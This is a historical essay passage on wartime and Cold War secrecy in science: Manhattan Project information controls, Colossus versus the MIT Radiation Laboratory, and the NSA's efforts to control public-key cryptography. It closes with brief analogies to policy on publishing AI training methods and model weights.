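As Ptak notes, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak published a paper in the *Physical Review* in 1940, reporting that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. In the account that historians usually give, Flyorov searched foreign journals for responses in early 1942 and saw that the leading Western physicists had stopped writing about fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. His letter may not have been decisive, because Soviet agents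 in Britain had already reported on the work there. The lack of papers couldn't have taught Flyorov how to build a bomb, but it showed him that the problem was worth solving, which is valuable information for someone with the skill to solve it.

The Army investigated more than 1,500 leaks and instances of loose talk after September 1943, most of which turned out to be careless remarks, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Meanwhile, two spies at Los Alamos, the physicist Klaus Fuchs and the machinist David Greenglass, were passing technical details of the bomb's design to Moscow.

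The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet project used about 600,000 people, slightly more than the American project needed by the end of the war. The designs that spies passed on saved Soviet scientists some guesswork and wrong turns, but the country still had to build its own reactors and plants. Historians can't tell how much later the test would have come without the spies, or how much sooner if everything had been public.

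### Costs to allies and to civil research

Before 1946 the United States had gained from exchanging information with Britain. In the summer of 1941 British physicists shared a report that judged a uranium-235 bomb feasible, and Smyth lists it among the reasons the American government decided that autumn to enlarge its programme. British scientists later worked at Los Alamos.

Congress ended most of that exchange with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which moved the bomb programme from the Army to a civilian commission and kept the wartime controls on information. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* calls it the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information. The Act covered nuclear data even when private people produced them, a rule later known as "born secret". Britain lost access to work that its own scientists had helped to do. It was capable enough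 to start its own bomb project and test a weapon in October 1952, but the break forced it to repeat work and delayed it by a few years.

Civil research also suffered. The 1946 law reserved reactors and their fuel for the government, so companies had little reason or opportunity to develop nuclear power. A June 1953 newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, a group founded by former bomb scientists, reported a debate over changing the law in which one speaker said that nobody was willing to invest private money. He feared that the Russians might build an atomic power plant while Americans were still concentrating on weapons. A year later the Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its electricity grid. Other factors, including cheap coal and oil, also discouraged private investment, so the law was not the only cause of the slow start.

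### Reopening, 1945 to 1955

The government released Smyth's history within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It described the project in outline, including plutonium, and gave scientists a rough guide to what they could now discuss. Richard Tolman, a physicist who had advised Groves, chaired a committee on what else to release. Its members expected prolonged secrecy to weaken the country badly in perhaps twenty years. They favoured publishing facts that outsiders already knew or could easily work out, and results that would advance American science. The first declassification guides followed in 1946, and reviewers used them to decide, topic by topic, what to release.

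*How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) reprints parts of letters from that spring that show how cautious physicists remained. John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, had eighteen papers and letters that their authors had withheld during the war. In March he asked Condon, then president of the American Physical Society, whether to print them. Condon thought that further delay would only harm research, but he wanted Tate to check with Tolman first because of what he called "spy scare hysteria". Tolman replied that no law obliged an editor to ask anyone, but that a prudent one would seek advice because the Espionage Act might apply.

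Many of the papers appeared in the April 1946 issue, including two that reported the discovery of plutonium. The authors had submitted those two in January and March 1941, so other scientists waited five years to read them. The authors still got credit, and two of them, Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan, shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Reactor technology stayed closed much longer. Congress loosened the law in 1954 to let companies build power reactors and to let the government share more information with friendly countries. In August 1955 the United Nations held a conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, where American, Soviet, British and French scientists presented reactor data that their governments had kept secret. The data came out ten years after the war ended and didn't include weapon designs.

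Joliot-Curie had written to Szilard about the conference that March. He thought it would leave out much of what the release of nuclear energy meant for humanity, and he wanted scientists from all countries to meet separately to set out the dangers of nuclear weapons.

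## Case histories: Bletchley Park and the MIT Radiation Laboratory

Two other secret programmes of the Second World War ended very differently. Britain kept secret for thirty years the electronic machines that its codebreakers had used at Bletchley Park, a country house in Buckinghamshire. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the physicists who had developed radar began writing up their work before the war was over, and a commercial publisher sold the books. Comparing the two cases lets us ask whether the length of secrecy matters, as well as secrecy itself.

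### What Colossus did

German army headquarters sent their most important radio messages by teleprinter, using a cipher machine made by the Lorenz company. The machine had twelve wheels, each ringed with small pins that could be up or down. As the wheels turned, they produced a stream of characters that disguised the message. The British, who called the cipher Tunny, worked out the machine's structure without seeing one. To read a message, they still needed the pin patterns and each wheel's starting position, which changed with every message.

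In late 1942 the Bletchley mathematician Bill Tutte found a way to recover the cipher wheels' starting positions by counting. Five of the wheels could start in 22 million combinations, but Tutte's method let codebreakers find the positions of the first two separately, by trying 1,271 pairs (Haigh and Priestley, *Contextualizing Colossus*, 2020). For each pair, someone had to go through several thousand characters and count how often the message and the wheels' output agreed. The pair with the highest count was probably right. The arithmetic was simple, but there was far too much to do by hand.

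Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician, ran the section that mechanised the counting. Its first machine, nicknamed Heath Robinson, compared two loops of paper tape that engineers struggled to keep in step. Tommy Flowers, who led research on telephone switching at the Post Office laboratory at Dollis Hill in London, proposed replacing one tape with electronic circuits that imitated the cipher machine's wheels. He built the first Colossus, which had about 1,600 valves (vacuum tubes used as fast electronic switches), read tape at 5,000 characters a second, and finished its first job on 5 February 1944.

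At that speed, 1,271 passes through a message of 5,000 characters took about 21 minutes. Later models tested five pairs of positions on each pass, which cut the time to about four minutes. Colossus helped to find the positions of the first five wheels. Another team then worked out the rest by hand, and separate machines decrypted the message. By March 1944 Colossus was handling about 15 messages a day, compared with one for each Robinson. Ten Colossi were in use before the war ended.

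Flowers's team benefited from a concentrated state effort. In February 1943 the military chiefs authorised whatever staff and materials the Post Office needed for the work on Tunny. Haigh and Priestley estimate that the detailed design and construction of the first Colossus took only about four months, because work on the Robinsons had already supplied many of the parts. For the later models, the engineers went straight from a circuit on paper to the full-scale machine. When one of them, Allen Coombs, suggested skipping the trial version on a peacetime job, his superiors rejected the idea.

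Secrecy also wasted effort. Randell (1980) reports in *The COLOSSUS* that Flowers, before he worked for Bletchley, helped on a device that aimed anti-aircraft guns by sound. He had clearance for radar, so he knew that the device would probably be obsolete before it was finished, but he wasn't allowed to tell his colleagues. Secrecy between allies was more wasteful. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, built a million-dollar machine to attack Enigma, Germany's more widely used cipher, while the British were refusing to share their methods. Haigh and Priestley report that the machine achieved little. After the two governments agreed to share, the office-machine company NCR built 121 working machines.

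### Thirty years of silence

Newman thought Colossus had no further use once Germany surrendered, because its circuits imitated the wheels of one German machine. In June 1945 he proposed keeping two, saving the counters and tape readers from the others for computing projects British laboratories were planning, and returning the remaining parts to Dollis Hill for scrap. Edward Travis, the head of Bletchley Park, agreed. Flowers burned his drawings on orders. The two surviving machines stayed in secret use, one of them possibly until about 1961. A long technical report that three codebreakers wrote in 1945 also survived, and the government released it in 2000.

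Alan Turing, the mathematician whose 1936 paper described a universal computing machine, also worked at Bletchley. Turing's war work was still a "complete mystery" when the computer scientist Brian Randell began to look into it in about 1971 (Randell, 2012). *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus* (Ward, 2013) describes the very guarded replies Randell received to his letters. In 1972 he asked the prime minister to declassify the machines, and was promised only that an official history would be written and kept secret.

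In October 1975 the British government released some captioned photographs of Colossus and let its builders talk about it, within limits, but kept its detailed design and purpose secret. GCHQ, the agency that succeeded Bletchley Park, was still publishing previously unseen pictures in January 2024, according to Communications of the ACM.

The long secrecy denied Colossus's builders credit for decades and damaged the historical record. Randell had to rely on people recalling events of thirty years earlier without access to their files, and many of them had tried to forget. He wrote that Flowers built Colossus without Bletchley's official support. Haigh and Priestley found in the archives that Newman had backed the idea from March 1943, and Randell welcomed their corrections in SIGCIS's *Colossus and the lone genius* (2020), an email discussion among historians of computing. *Colossus and Programmability*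 (Haigh and Priestley, 2018) traces the common but exaggerated belief that Colossus was a programmable computer partly to the old secrecy about what it could do.

### Did secrecy cost Britain its computer industry?

The philosopher Jack Copeland has argued that if eight Colossi had become public in 1945, Turing, Newman and Flowers would soon have adapted them for science, and that the internet and the personal computer might have arrived a decade or more earlier. A more modest claim is that Britain had the world's best builders of electronic machines and stopped them from using or advertising what they knew.

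Flowers's experience gives this some support. In September 1945 he and his colleague William Chandler spent about six weeks visiting American computing groups. In Philadelphia they saw ENIAC, a calculating machine with about 18,000 valves, and heard the plans for its successor, EDVAC. They couldn't say anything about Colossus. Britain now had the advantage over the Americans that Szilard had seen in one-sided secrecy, but its engineers couldn't use their best work to win contracts or recruits.

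Soon after the trip, Flowers's director, Gordon Radley, took him off a project that was leading towards computers and put him back on telephones. Turing had moved to the National Physical Laboratory, a government research centre, where he designed a computer called the ACE. He wanted Chandler and Coombs to build it at Dollis Hill, but the plan fell through, and he grew frustrated with the lack of progress. Secrecy kept him from telling uncleared colleagues his best reason for trusting Post Office engineers with thousands of valves.

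But Radley knew all about Colossus, since he had supervised the work for Bletchley from the start. He moved Flowers because the telephone network needed him, and making Colossus public would not have changed that. Flowers also kept using what he had learned. Randell reports that Flowers's group had the basic design of an all-electronic telephone exchange by about 1950. Chandler and Coombs built a computer called MOSAIC, based largely on an early version of Turing's design.

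Colossus also lacked the feature that mattered most in 1945, a program stored in the same fast memory as its data. Stored programs let users give a modern computer a new task by loading different instructions, but Colossus had to be set up with switches and plugs. One codebreaker showed that it could be made to multiply, but the effort wasn't worth it. When the war ended, the United States declined a Colossus and asked for a Robinson, which was slower but could compare any two tapes.

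The plan for a stored-program computer reached Britain from the United States. In June 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann drafted a report on EDVAC that circulated well beyond the project. Turing cited it in his ACE proposal, which was more detailed. Newman became a professor at Manchester in October 1945 and sent his colleague David Rees to Philadelphia the next summer to hear lectures on EDVAC. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge also attended.

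Newman explained the idea of a stored-program computer to two radar engineers, Frederic Williams and Tom Kilburn, who had joined him at Manchester. In June 1948 their small machine became the first to run a program from its own electronic memory. Wilkes's much more useful EDSAC followed at Cambridge in May 1949. So Britain was ahead of the United States in stored-program computers three years after the war, even though it had kept Colossus secret.

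Codebreakers could help one another without explaining why. Newman's allies apparently arranged for Douglas Hartree, an influential physicist, to see the Colossi so that he would support the Manchester project. The memorandum that went with Turing's proposal left out his war work but mentioned that Travis would support him. Andrew Herbert, chairman of the trustees of the National Museum of Computing, told The Record that many people who used Colossus later became leaders of British computing. Flowers thought that wartime practice with electronic logic let engineers like him start on stored-program computers as soon as they heard of them.

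Companies soon followed. The electrical firm Ferranti delivered a commercial version of the Manchester machine in 1951. The same year, the catering company J. Lyons began running office work on LEO, a computer it had developed from EDSAC. Britain fell behind over the next two decades. American makers sold to a much larger home market, and American military agencies bought early machines in quantity. British governments encouraged a series of mergers that ended in 1968 with one main national company, ICL. Historians disagree about how much each cause mattered, but these causes took effect after British firms were already selling computers, so secrecy about Colossus can't explain much of the decline.

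Secrecy still caused some losses. At Bletchley, Turing developed a statistical method for deciding, as evidence comes in, when there is enough of it. The statistician Abraham Wald found the method independently, developed it further and published it, so the field had it soon after the war under Wald's name. Nobody knows how many engineers might have joined Flowers had they known what he had built. Copeland's claim about the internet is too strong, because Colossus was designed for one cipher.

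### The Radiation Laboratory

Radar finds an object by sending out short pulses of radio waves and timing the echo. In 1925 American physicists, including Gregory Breit, who later ran the censorship committee for physics journals, openly used the technique to measure the height of a layer of the upper atmosphere. In the 1930s several countries developed military radar in secret. British coastal stations used long waves, which needed large aerials, so it was hard to fit good radar into a fighter aircraft. Microwaves, with a wavelength of about ten centimetres, would allow much smaller aerials, but nobody could generate them with enough power.

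British physicists solved the problem in 1940 with the cavity magnetron, a small copper device that produced far more microwave power than any American tube. Britain was short of factories and engineers to exploit it, so that September Sir Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the government, led a mission to the United States with a magnetron and a full account of British military research. Britain was giving some of its best secrets to a country that was still neutral, in exchange for industrial help. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the visitors and an American committee laid out the structure of a radar programme over three weeks.

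The committee placed the work at MIT and gave it the deliberately vague name Radiation Laboratory. Its history appears in Henney (1953), *Index*, the final volume of the laboratory's published series, with essays by Karl Compton, MIT's president, and Lee DuBridge, the laboratory's director. About fifteen physicists met for the first time on 10 November 1940. By mid-January they had a crude radar working on an MIT roof, and by March they were flying one in a bomber. The laboratory had just over 400 staff when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and nearly 4,000 by the end of the war. It worked on about 100 models of radar, for uses that included finding submarines, aiming guns and bombing through cloud. Manufacturers had produced more than $1.5 billion worth of equipment that originated there, and another $1 billion was on order.

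People cleared for the secret work had wide access to it. The laboratory gave its first aircraft set to Bell Labs in May 1941 to develop further and produce. It worked with the manufacturer Raytheon on a magnetron for three-centimetre waves, and they had one running that spring. Scientists came from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, some of them for long stays. DuBridge wrote that the laboratory's groups kept in close touch with one another, and he considered their cooperation its most important feature. He was praising his own organisation, but the speed of the work is consistent with his account, and findings seem to have moved between teams about as freely as a pooled project needs.

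*Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study released by the US Defense Department, also credits central direction. It attributes the American lag in radar before the war partly to a compartmentalised research effort that nobody directed, and the German difficulties to rival agencies that communicated badly. But the MIT group also started from British designs, and Bell Labs supplied it with magnetrons copied from them, so it is hard to tell how much of its speed came from its organisation and how much from Britain's earlier work.

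### Publishing the results

Near the end of the war, the Radiation Laboratory set up an Office of Publications under the physicist Louis Ridenour. Its staff stayed for six to nine months after the other projects closed and wrote most of a 28-volume series, which drew on work from all the Allied radar laboratories. McGraw-Hill, a commercial publisher, published the technical volumes between 1947 and 1951. Most volumes cover components and principles, such as magnetrons, aerials, amplifiers and crystal detectors, so a reader could use them to design a television transmitter as well as a gunsight.

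Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, wrote in his foreword that the purpose was to save later researchers from repeating old work, and that it was important to record failures as well as successes. Commercial laboratories seldom publish their failures, so in this respect the radar engineers told the public more than most companies would have in peacetime.

Some of the work stayed secret. Bush directed readers who wanted to know more to summary reports that were still restricted to authorised people in 1953. The Radio Research Laboratory at Harvard, which had about 800 staff and developed ways to jam enemy radar, never released much about its work. The government published the knowledge it expected civilians to use and withheld the means of defeating radar.

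The delay was temporary, but it lasted about seven years. The three-centimetre magnetron was running in spring 1941, and the volume on magnetrons appeared in 1948. By then the people who had built the magnetron had spent years using their knowledge for other work.

### From radar to telephones, scanners and transistors

The discovery of magnetic resonance shows that some researchers had little need for the books. Certain atomic nuclei in a magnetic field absorb radio waves at a particular frequency, and detecting this takes sensitive radio equipment. In late 1945 Edward Purcell, Henry Torrey and Robert Pound, who had stayed at MIT to write volumes of the series, detected the effect in paraffin wax. They published the result in January 1946, before the first volume came out. Felix Bloch and his colleagues at Stanford detected it in water at about the same time, and Bloch and Purcell shared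 the 1952 Nobel Prize in Physics. Chemists now use magnetic resonance to identify molecules, and hospitals use it to scan patients.

Bloch had learned modern electronics at the Harvard jamming laboratory. Only one of the two discoverers came from a laboratory that published its work, but both were free to return to university research and use the skills they had picked up.

Valves handled the weak echoes of microwave radar poorly, so receivers used a small piece of semiconductor, either silicon or germanium, touched by a fine wire. Allied laboratories and their contractors learned to make these materials much purer and more uniform. In December 1947 Bell Labs built the first transistor, using germanium. It had taken part in the wartime programme, so it didn't have to wait for Torrey and Charles Whitmer's *Crystal Rectifiers*, published in 1948.

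AT&T also used microwaves for communication. In November 1947 it opened a chain of relay towers between New York and Boston, and by 1951 a longer chain carried telephone calls and television across the country. Again, the company that moved first had held clearance during the war. The Radiation Laboratory's books mattered more to people who had been outside the wartime work, such as students, small firms and engineers in other countries, and they became standard texts in microwave engineering and control theory. That benefit is harder to trace to a particular invention, but it isn't necessarily small.

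The series, which opened up the laboratory's secret wartime work, also contributed to the Manchester computer. Williams visited MIT soon after the war to help with the volumes on electronic circuits, and he saw people trying to store radar echoes on the cathode-ray tubes used for radar screens. He then developed a way of storing numbers on them. This became the memory of the 1948 machine, the part Colossus had most conspicuously lacked.

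### Temporary and lasting secrecy

| | Colossus | Radiation Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Who could learn during the war | About 330 people in Newman's section and a team of Post Office engineers | Nearly 4,000 staff, contractors, the armed forces and visiting Allied scientists |
| When outsiders could read about it | Photographs in 1975, the main technical report in 2000 | Technical volumes from 1947 to 1951 |
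| What people took with them | Skills they could use but not explain | Skills they could use, teach and publish |
| What industry followed | Early British computers, indirectly | Microwave relays, crystal electronics and new firms around Boston |

The last row of the table invites the conclusion that publication produced the industry. But the American laboratory had about twelve times as many people as Newman's section. It developed general-purpose components, while Colossus served one task, and the companies that later sold civil products had worked on the radar sets. The American economy was also much larger and had suffered far less from the war. MIT opened a successor laboratory in July 1946 with military money, so many of the same people continued in the same field. (Economists have since estimated how much American wartime research spending did for local industry, but spending and publication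 are separate things.)

The governments also chose what to publish by its subject. Britain expected to go on breaking other countries' codes, so it had a lasting reason to hide its methods. The United States wanted airlines and telephone companies to use microwaves. If governments keep secret the work with the fewest civil uses, that work will lead to less industry even if secrecy does no harm.

The Harvard jamming laboratory is a useful third case because it was more like the MIT laboratory than Bletchley Park was. The two laboratories had the same government sponsor and both worked on radio and microwaves, but the Harvard one stayed secret. Its director, Frederick Terman, returned to Stanford, recruited former colleagues and built up the electronics research that helped to create Silicon Valley. This suggests that an industry can grow despite lasting secrecy. Like Newman and Turing, Terman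 and his colleagues could change jobs and apply what they knew to new problems.

These cases suggest that a state can run a large secret programme and publish most of its general results within a few years. They also suggest that people can build on secret work without revealing it, if their government lets them leave. Long secrecy still denies them credit and keeps the details from outsiders. Neither case shows how much faster computing or microwave technology would have developed if all the work had been open from the start. Both programmes also belonged to the same side in the same war, and Gross and Sampat, who studied the American wartime research office, caution that there are limits to applying its lessons to other crises.

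Machine learning shares features with both programmes. Its training methods have civil uses in almost every industry, which would give a government reason to release them after a war, as the United States did with microwave components. But the same methods can produce models that find flaws in software and encryption, and codebreaking agencies have tended to keep such abilities secret for decades. A state might release the general methods and hold back the ones that give it an advantage, much as the United States released its work on radar and held back its work on jamming.

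A seven-year wait to publish a magnetron design was tolerable because an engineer in 1948 could still learn a great deal from a 1941 design. The same delay would matter more in AI, where the best open-weight models now trail the closed ones by months. If governments classified training methods during a three-year war and took two more years to clear them for publication, the methods would be at least two years out of date when outsiders could read about them.

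## Case history: cryptography in the Cold War and after

Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, stayed secret in Britain and the United States after the Second World War. In Britain, GCHQ was responsible for it. In the United States, President Truman created the National Security Agency (NSA) by a secret order in 1952. The agency tried to control all American work on codes, and nearly succeeded for about 25 years. Then a few university researchers published methods that the NSA regarded as secret, and the government spent more than twenty years trying to regain control.

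### How the monopoly worked

Claude Shannon of Bell Labs published a mathematical theory of secret communication in 1949, and the journalist David Kahn published a long history, *The Codebreakers*, in 1967. Between those dates, almost no important work openly about cryptography was published in the United States. Laws of 1933 and 1950 punished people who revealed the government's own code secrets, but private mathematicians were free to work on codes and publish the results. Few had a reason to, because governments bought most of the equipment and employed most of the experts. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in 1977, told Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) that the only other early buyers of encryption were drug dealers.

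The career of Horst Feistel, a German-born cipher designer, shows the NSA's power over people who relied on government money. In the 1950s he built a research group at an Air Force laboratory to develop ciphers that would let American aircraft recognise one another. The group dissolved late in the decade, apparently because of the NSA. He tried again at Mitre, a defence contractor, but gave up under what people there believed was pressure from the agency. He then moved to IBM, which was building cash machines for Lloyds Bank in London. The bank feared that a thief inside the telephone system could order every machine to dispense its cash. IBM had a paying customer and didn't need the NSA's approval to serve it.

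IBM's cipher became the basis of the Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data and banks soon used too. The NSA couldn't prevent a public cipher, but it could influence the design. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, it pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so cutting eight bits made the search 256 times easier. Inman said in 1979 that claims of NSA interference were "totally false", but documents released since then contradict him.

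### One idea, discovered twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, usually by sending it with a courier. A network of 1,000 people needs 499,500 keys if each pair has its own. An army can organise that at great expense, but strangers doing business over a telephone line can't.

James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, found a way round the problem. According to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998), he got the idea from an unknown Bell Labs researcher of the Second World War, who had suggested that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver, who knew the noise, could subtract it, and the sender would need no secret. In 1970 Ellis proved that a cipher could work in the same way, though he had no practical method.

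His colleague Clifford Cocks supplied one in 1973. It relies on multiplying two large prime numbers being easy, while recovering them from the product is very hard. In an example with small numbers, the receiver multiplies 3 by 11 and publishes the product, 33, with the instruction to cube any message and keep the remainder after dividing by 33. To send the number 4, anyone can compute 4³ = 64 and send the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4. Finding the secret exponent, 7, requires knowing that 33 is 3 times 11. That is easy to work out for 33, but nobody has a practical way to factor a product hundreds of digits long on ordinary computers.

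Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, used a different hard problem. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) described a way to send a message securely when the sender and recipient share no information that an interceptor lacks. Methods of this kind rely on powers of a number. Suppose two people agree openly on the numbers 3 and 17. One secretly picks 6 and announces the remainder when 3⁶ is divided by 17, which is 15. The other secretly picks 7 and announces the remainder for 3⁷, which is 11. Each then raises the other's announced number to their own secret power and finds the remainder after dividing by 17. Both get 8, which they can use as a key without ever having sent it. With very large numbers, an eavesdropper who sees the announcements can't feasibly work out the secret powers.

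All of this stayed secret. During the 1974–75 academic year, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford and Ralph Merkle at Berkeley had the same basic idea without knowing of GCHQ's work. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman published "New Directions in Cryptography", which set out the exchange of powers described above. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT read it and by 1977 had a method based on prime numbers, much like Cocks's, which they named RSA after their initials. The field became known as public-key cryptography because each user publishes one key for locking messages and keeps a second key secret for unlocking them.

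The agencies were following this work. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre, reports that Ellis reviewed the Stanford idea in a classified paper in July 1976 and judged that its inventors knew little about how to make it work. The inventors had a method a month later. In October an NSA official, Andrew Arenth, wrote a memorandum headed "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret".

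Outsiders took four or five years to reach Ellis's idea and two to four to reach the working methods. They didn't know there was anything to find, and very few of them were looking. Modern AI has far more people working on similar problems, so a secret method would probably stay secret for less time.

### What each discovery led to

GCHQ had made little use of its discovery by the time researchers outside government made it too. In December 1977 Ellis wrote that the agency was considering applications, but that many colleagues feared an impostor could pose as one of the parties. Diffie and Hellman's paper had already proposed a remedy, the digital signature, which lets anyone check who sent a message. The NSA built public-key methods into a secure telephone that reached users in 1987, ten years after RSA became public. It had installed over 300,000 of these phones by the mid-1990s.

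The published version spread quickly among researchers. After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, about 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. RSA's inventors founded a company, other mathematicians looked for weaknesses and new uses, and the methods became the basis of secure shopping and banking on the internet. Diffie tracked Ellis down in 1982 and took him to a pub in Cheltenham, where Ellis avoided admitting anything. Asecuritysite's *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019) quotes Ellis's remark to Diffie about the two discoveries: "you people made much more of it than we did."

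Ellis didn't regard keeping the idea secret as a failure. Most scientists publish because a discovery gains its value by spreading, but Ellis argues in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible about it. His codebreaking agency could leave the idea unused because it had couriers for its keys.

GCHQ's secrecy about public-key cryptography may have delayed its civil use very little. Inman recalled that strong encryption had "a supply but no demand" outside governments for years after 1976. Mass demand came with online commerce in the 1990s, and earlier publication would not have brought that forward much. The larger risk was that nobody outside the agencies would discover the idea. Companies would then have reached the 1990s without it, and the agencies could have decided when, or whether, to release it.

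GCHQ acknowledged its part in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* describes the release of six papers written between 1970 and 1987, and reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. Two more of Ellis's papers came out only in March 2016, according to The Register's *GCHQ* (2016).

### Warnings, secrecy orders and a failed bill

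In July 1977 a member named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Diffie and Hellman's paper. He pointed out that the government's list of weapons under export control included encryption, and warned that publishing or presenting encryption research without permission could be a crime. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The agency denied having told him to write, and a Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own.

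The letter had no legal force, but it changed what people did for a while. MIT stopped mailing the RSA report until its lawyers were satisfied. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publishing was legal, but that the university couldn't go to jail for him if a court disagreed. The lawyer also thought a professor could present the work more safely than students could. At the conference in October, Hellman gave the talks for Merkle and another student, Steve Pohlig, while they stood on the stage. The government did nothing, and MIT resumed mailing the report.

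The government did have the power to impose secrecy on inventors. In October 1977 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office sent him a secrecy order under a 1951 law. If he disclosed how the device worked to anyone but federal agents, he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Wallerstein (1982) notes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the order gave no reason, no end date and no indication of how to appeal.

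Davida objected publicly, and the government withdrew the order in June 1978. The official explanation was that his department had already issued the work as a technical report, so it could no longer be kept secret. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle also fought a secrecy order, on a cheap voice scrambler they had designed for citizens' band and marine radio. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, they learned from their patent attorneys that the NSA was behind it. The government lifted that order in October. Most secrecy orders apply to government-funded work or to large firms that have little reason to object. These two orders failed because the inventors were willing to fight and the press took their side.

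Inman had taken over the NSA the same month Meyer wrote his letter. His staff gave him a choice between doing nothing, seeking a new law and asking for voluntary cooperation. He tried for a law first, and his lawyers drafted a bill for a board that could suppress sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison terms of up to five years for offenders. Congress never seriously considered it. Many members wanted fewer military restrictions on trade, President Carter's officials worried about academic freedom, and the Watergate scandal and inquiries into the intelligence agencies had left the public suspicious.

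### Voluntary review

Inman then met with researchers at Berkeley. The meeting was hostile at first but became useful after a university official asked the faculty to suppose that Inman was telling the truth. In January 1979 he gave the first public speech by an NSA director, warning that uncontrolled publication could cause harm. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer.

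The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it had no security clearance and so couldn't judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. It proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. An author who disagreed with the NSA could appeal to a panel of five, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser, and could publish even if the panel sided with the NSA. Only Davida dissented. He thought that voluntary review might lead to compulsory review, and that nobody could draw a clear line between basic research and usable methods.

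By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. Later requests for changes were also rare, and the NSA even helped Shamir get out of a secrecy order that the Army had wanted. The low number is only partly reassuring, because an author with a highly sensitive result could choose not to submit it. The NSA itself worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. The system lasted about ten years until, by Inman's account, cryptography had too many uses for it to handle.

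Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy cryptography's arrangement with the NSA. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew one another and published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject better than they did. In machine learning, by contrast, NeurIPS alone receives more than 20,000 submissions a year, and no government agency knows more about training large models than the companies that build them.

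The NSA had more success with research money and technical standards, but it sometimes failed there too. It reviewed proposals sent to the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of American science, and let through the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history, nobody noticed the danger because he had worded the proposal too generally. When Adleman applied a few years later, the NSA offered to pay for his research itself. He refused, fearing that it would classify his results, and eventually got his civilian grant with a clause about reporting sensitive findings. However, the NSA persuaded the Office of Naval Research, a military funder, to consult it on future grants.

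In 1982 the National Bureau of Standards, which set civilian computer standards, invited proposals for a public-key standard, for which RSA was an obvious candidate. It dropped the plan at the NSA's request. Without a standard, companies were slower to build public-key methods into their products. The government could therefore delay the use of published research even after failing to stop its publication.

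### Software as a weapon

Export law still treated encryption, including software, as a munition like tanks and missiles. So by the early 1990s an American company could usually sell a product with strong encryption at home but had to weaken it for foreign customers. The usual limit was a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used idle computers to find one such key in about eight days.

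Individuals ignored or sidestepped the rules. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for three years, then dropped the case without charging him. Because the rules didn't apply to printed books, his supporters later published the program's source code as books, shipped them to Europe and scanned them there. Nobody could do this with the weights of a large AI model, because even the compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill hundreds of millions of pages.

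In 1993 the government proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption but let officials with legal authority recover the key. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes how companies, privacy groups and technical experts from across the political spectrum united against such policies, and the government had abandoned Clipper by 1996. Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) reported that Microsoft and others wanted to sell their best security products overseas, while the NSA and the FBI argued publicly for limits. American firms also had foreign competitors. A count in March 1994 found about 1,950 encryption products across 33 countries.

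Two academics challenged the rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he would need to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. A panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed in 1999, by two votes to one. The court then withdrew that decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

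Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law, which would count as exporting them. A district judge ruled against him in 1998. In April 2000 another appeals court reversed that ruling and held that source code is protected speech, but it sent the case back because the export rules had since changed. Bernstein and Junger established that principle, but neither won a final judgment against the rules. The two cases don't settle whether the principle covers model weights, which people can't read as they read source code.

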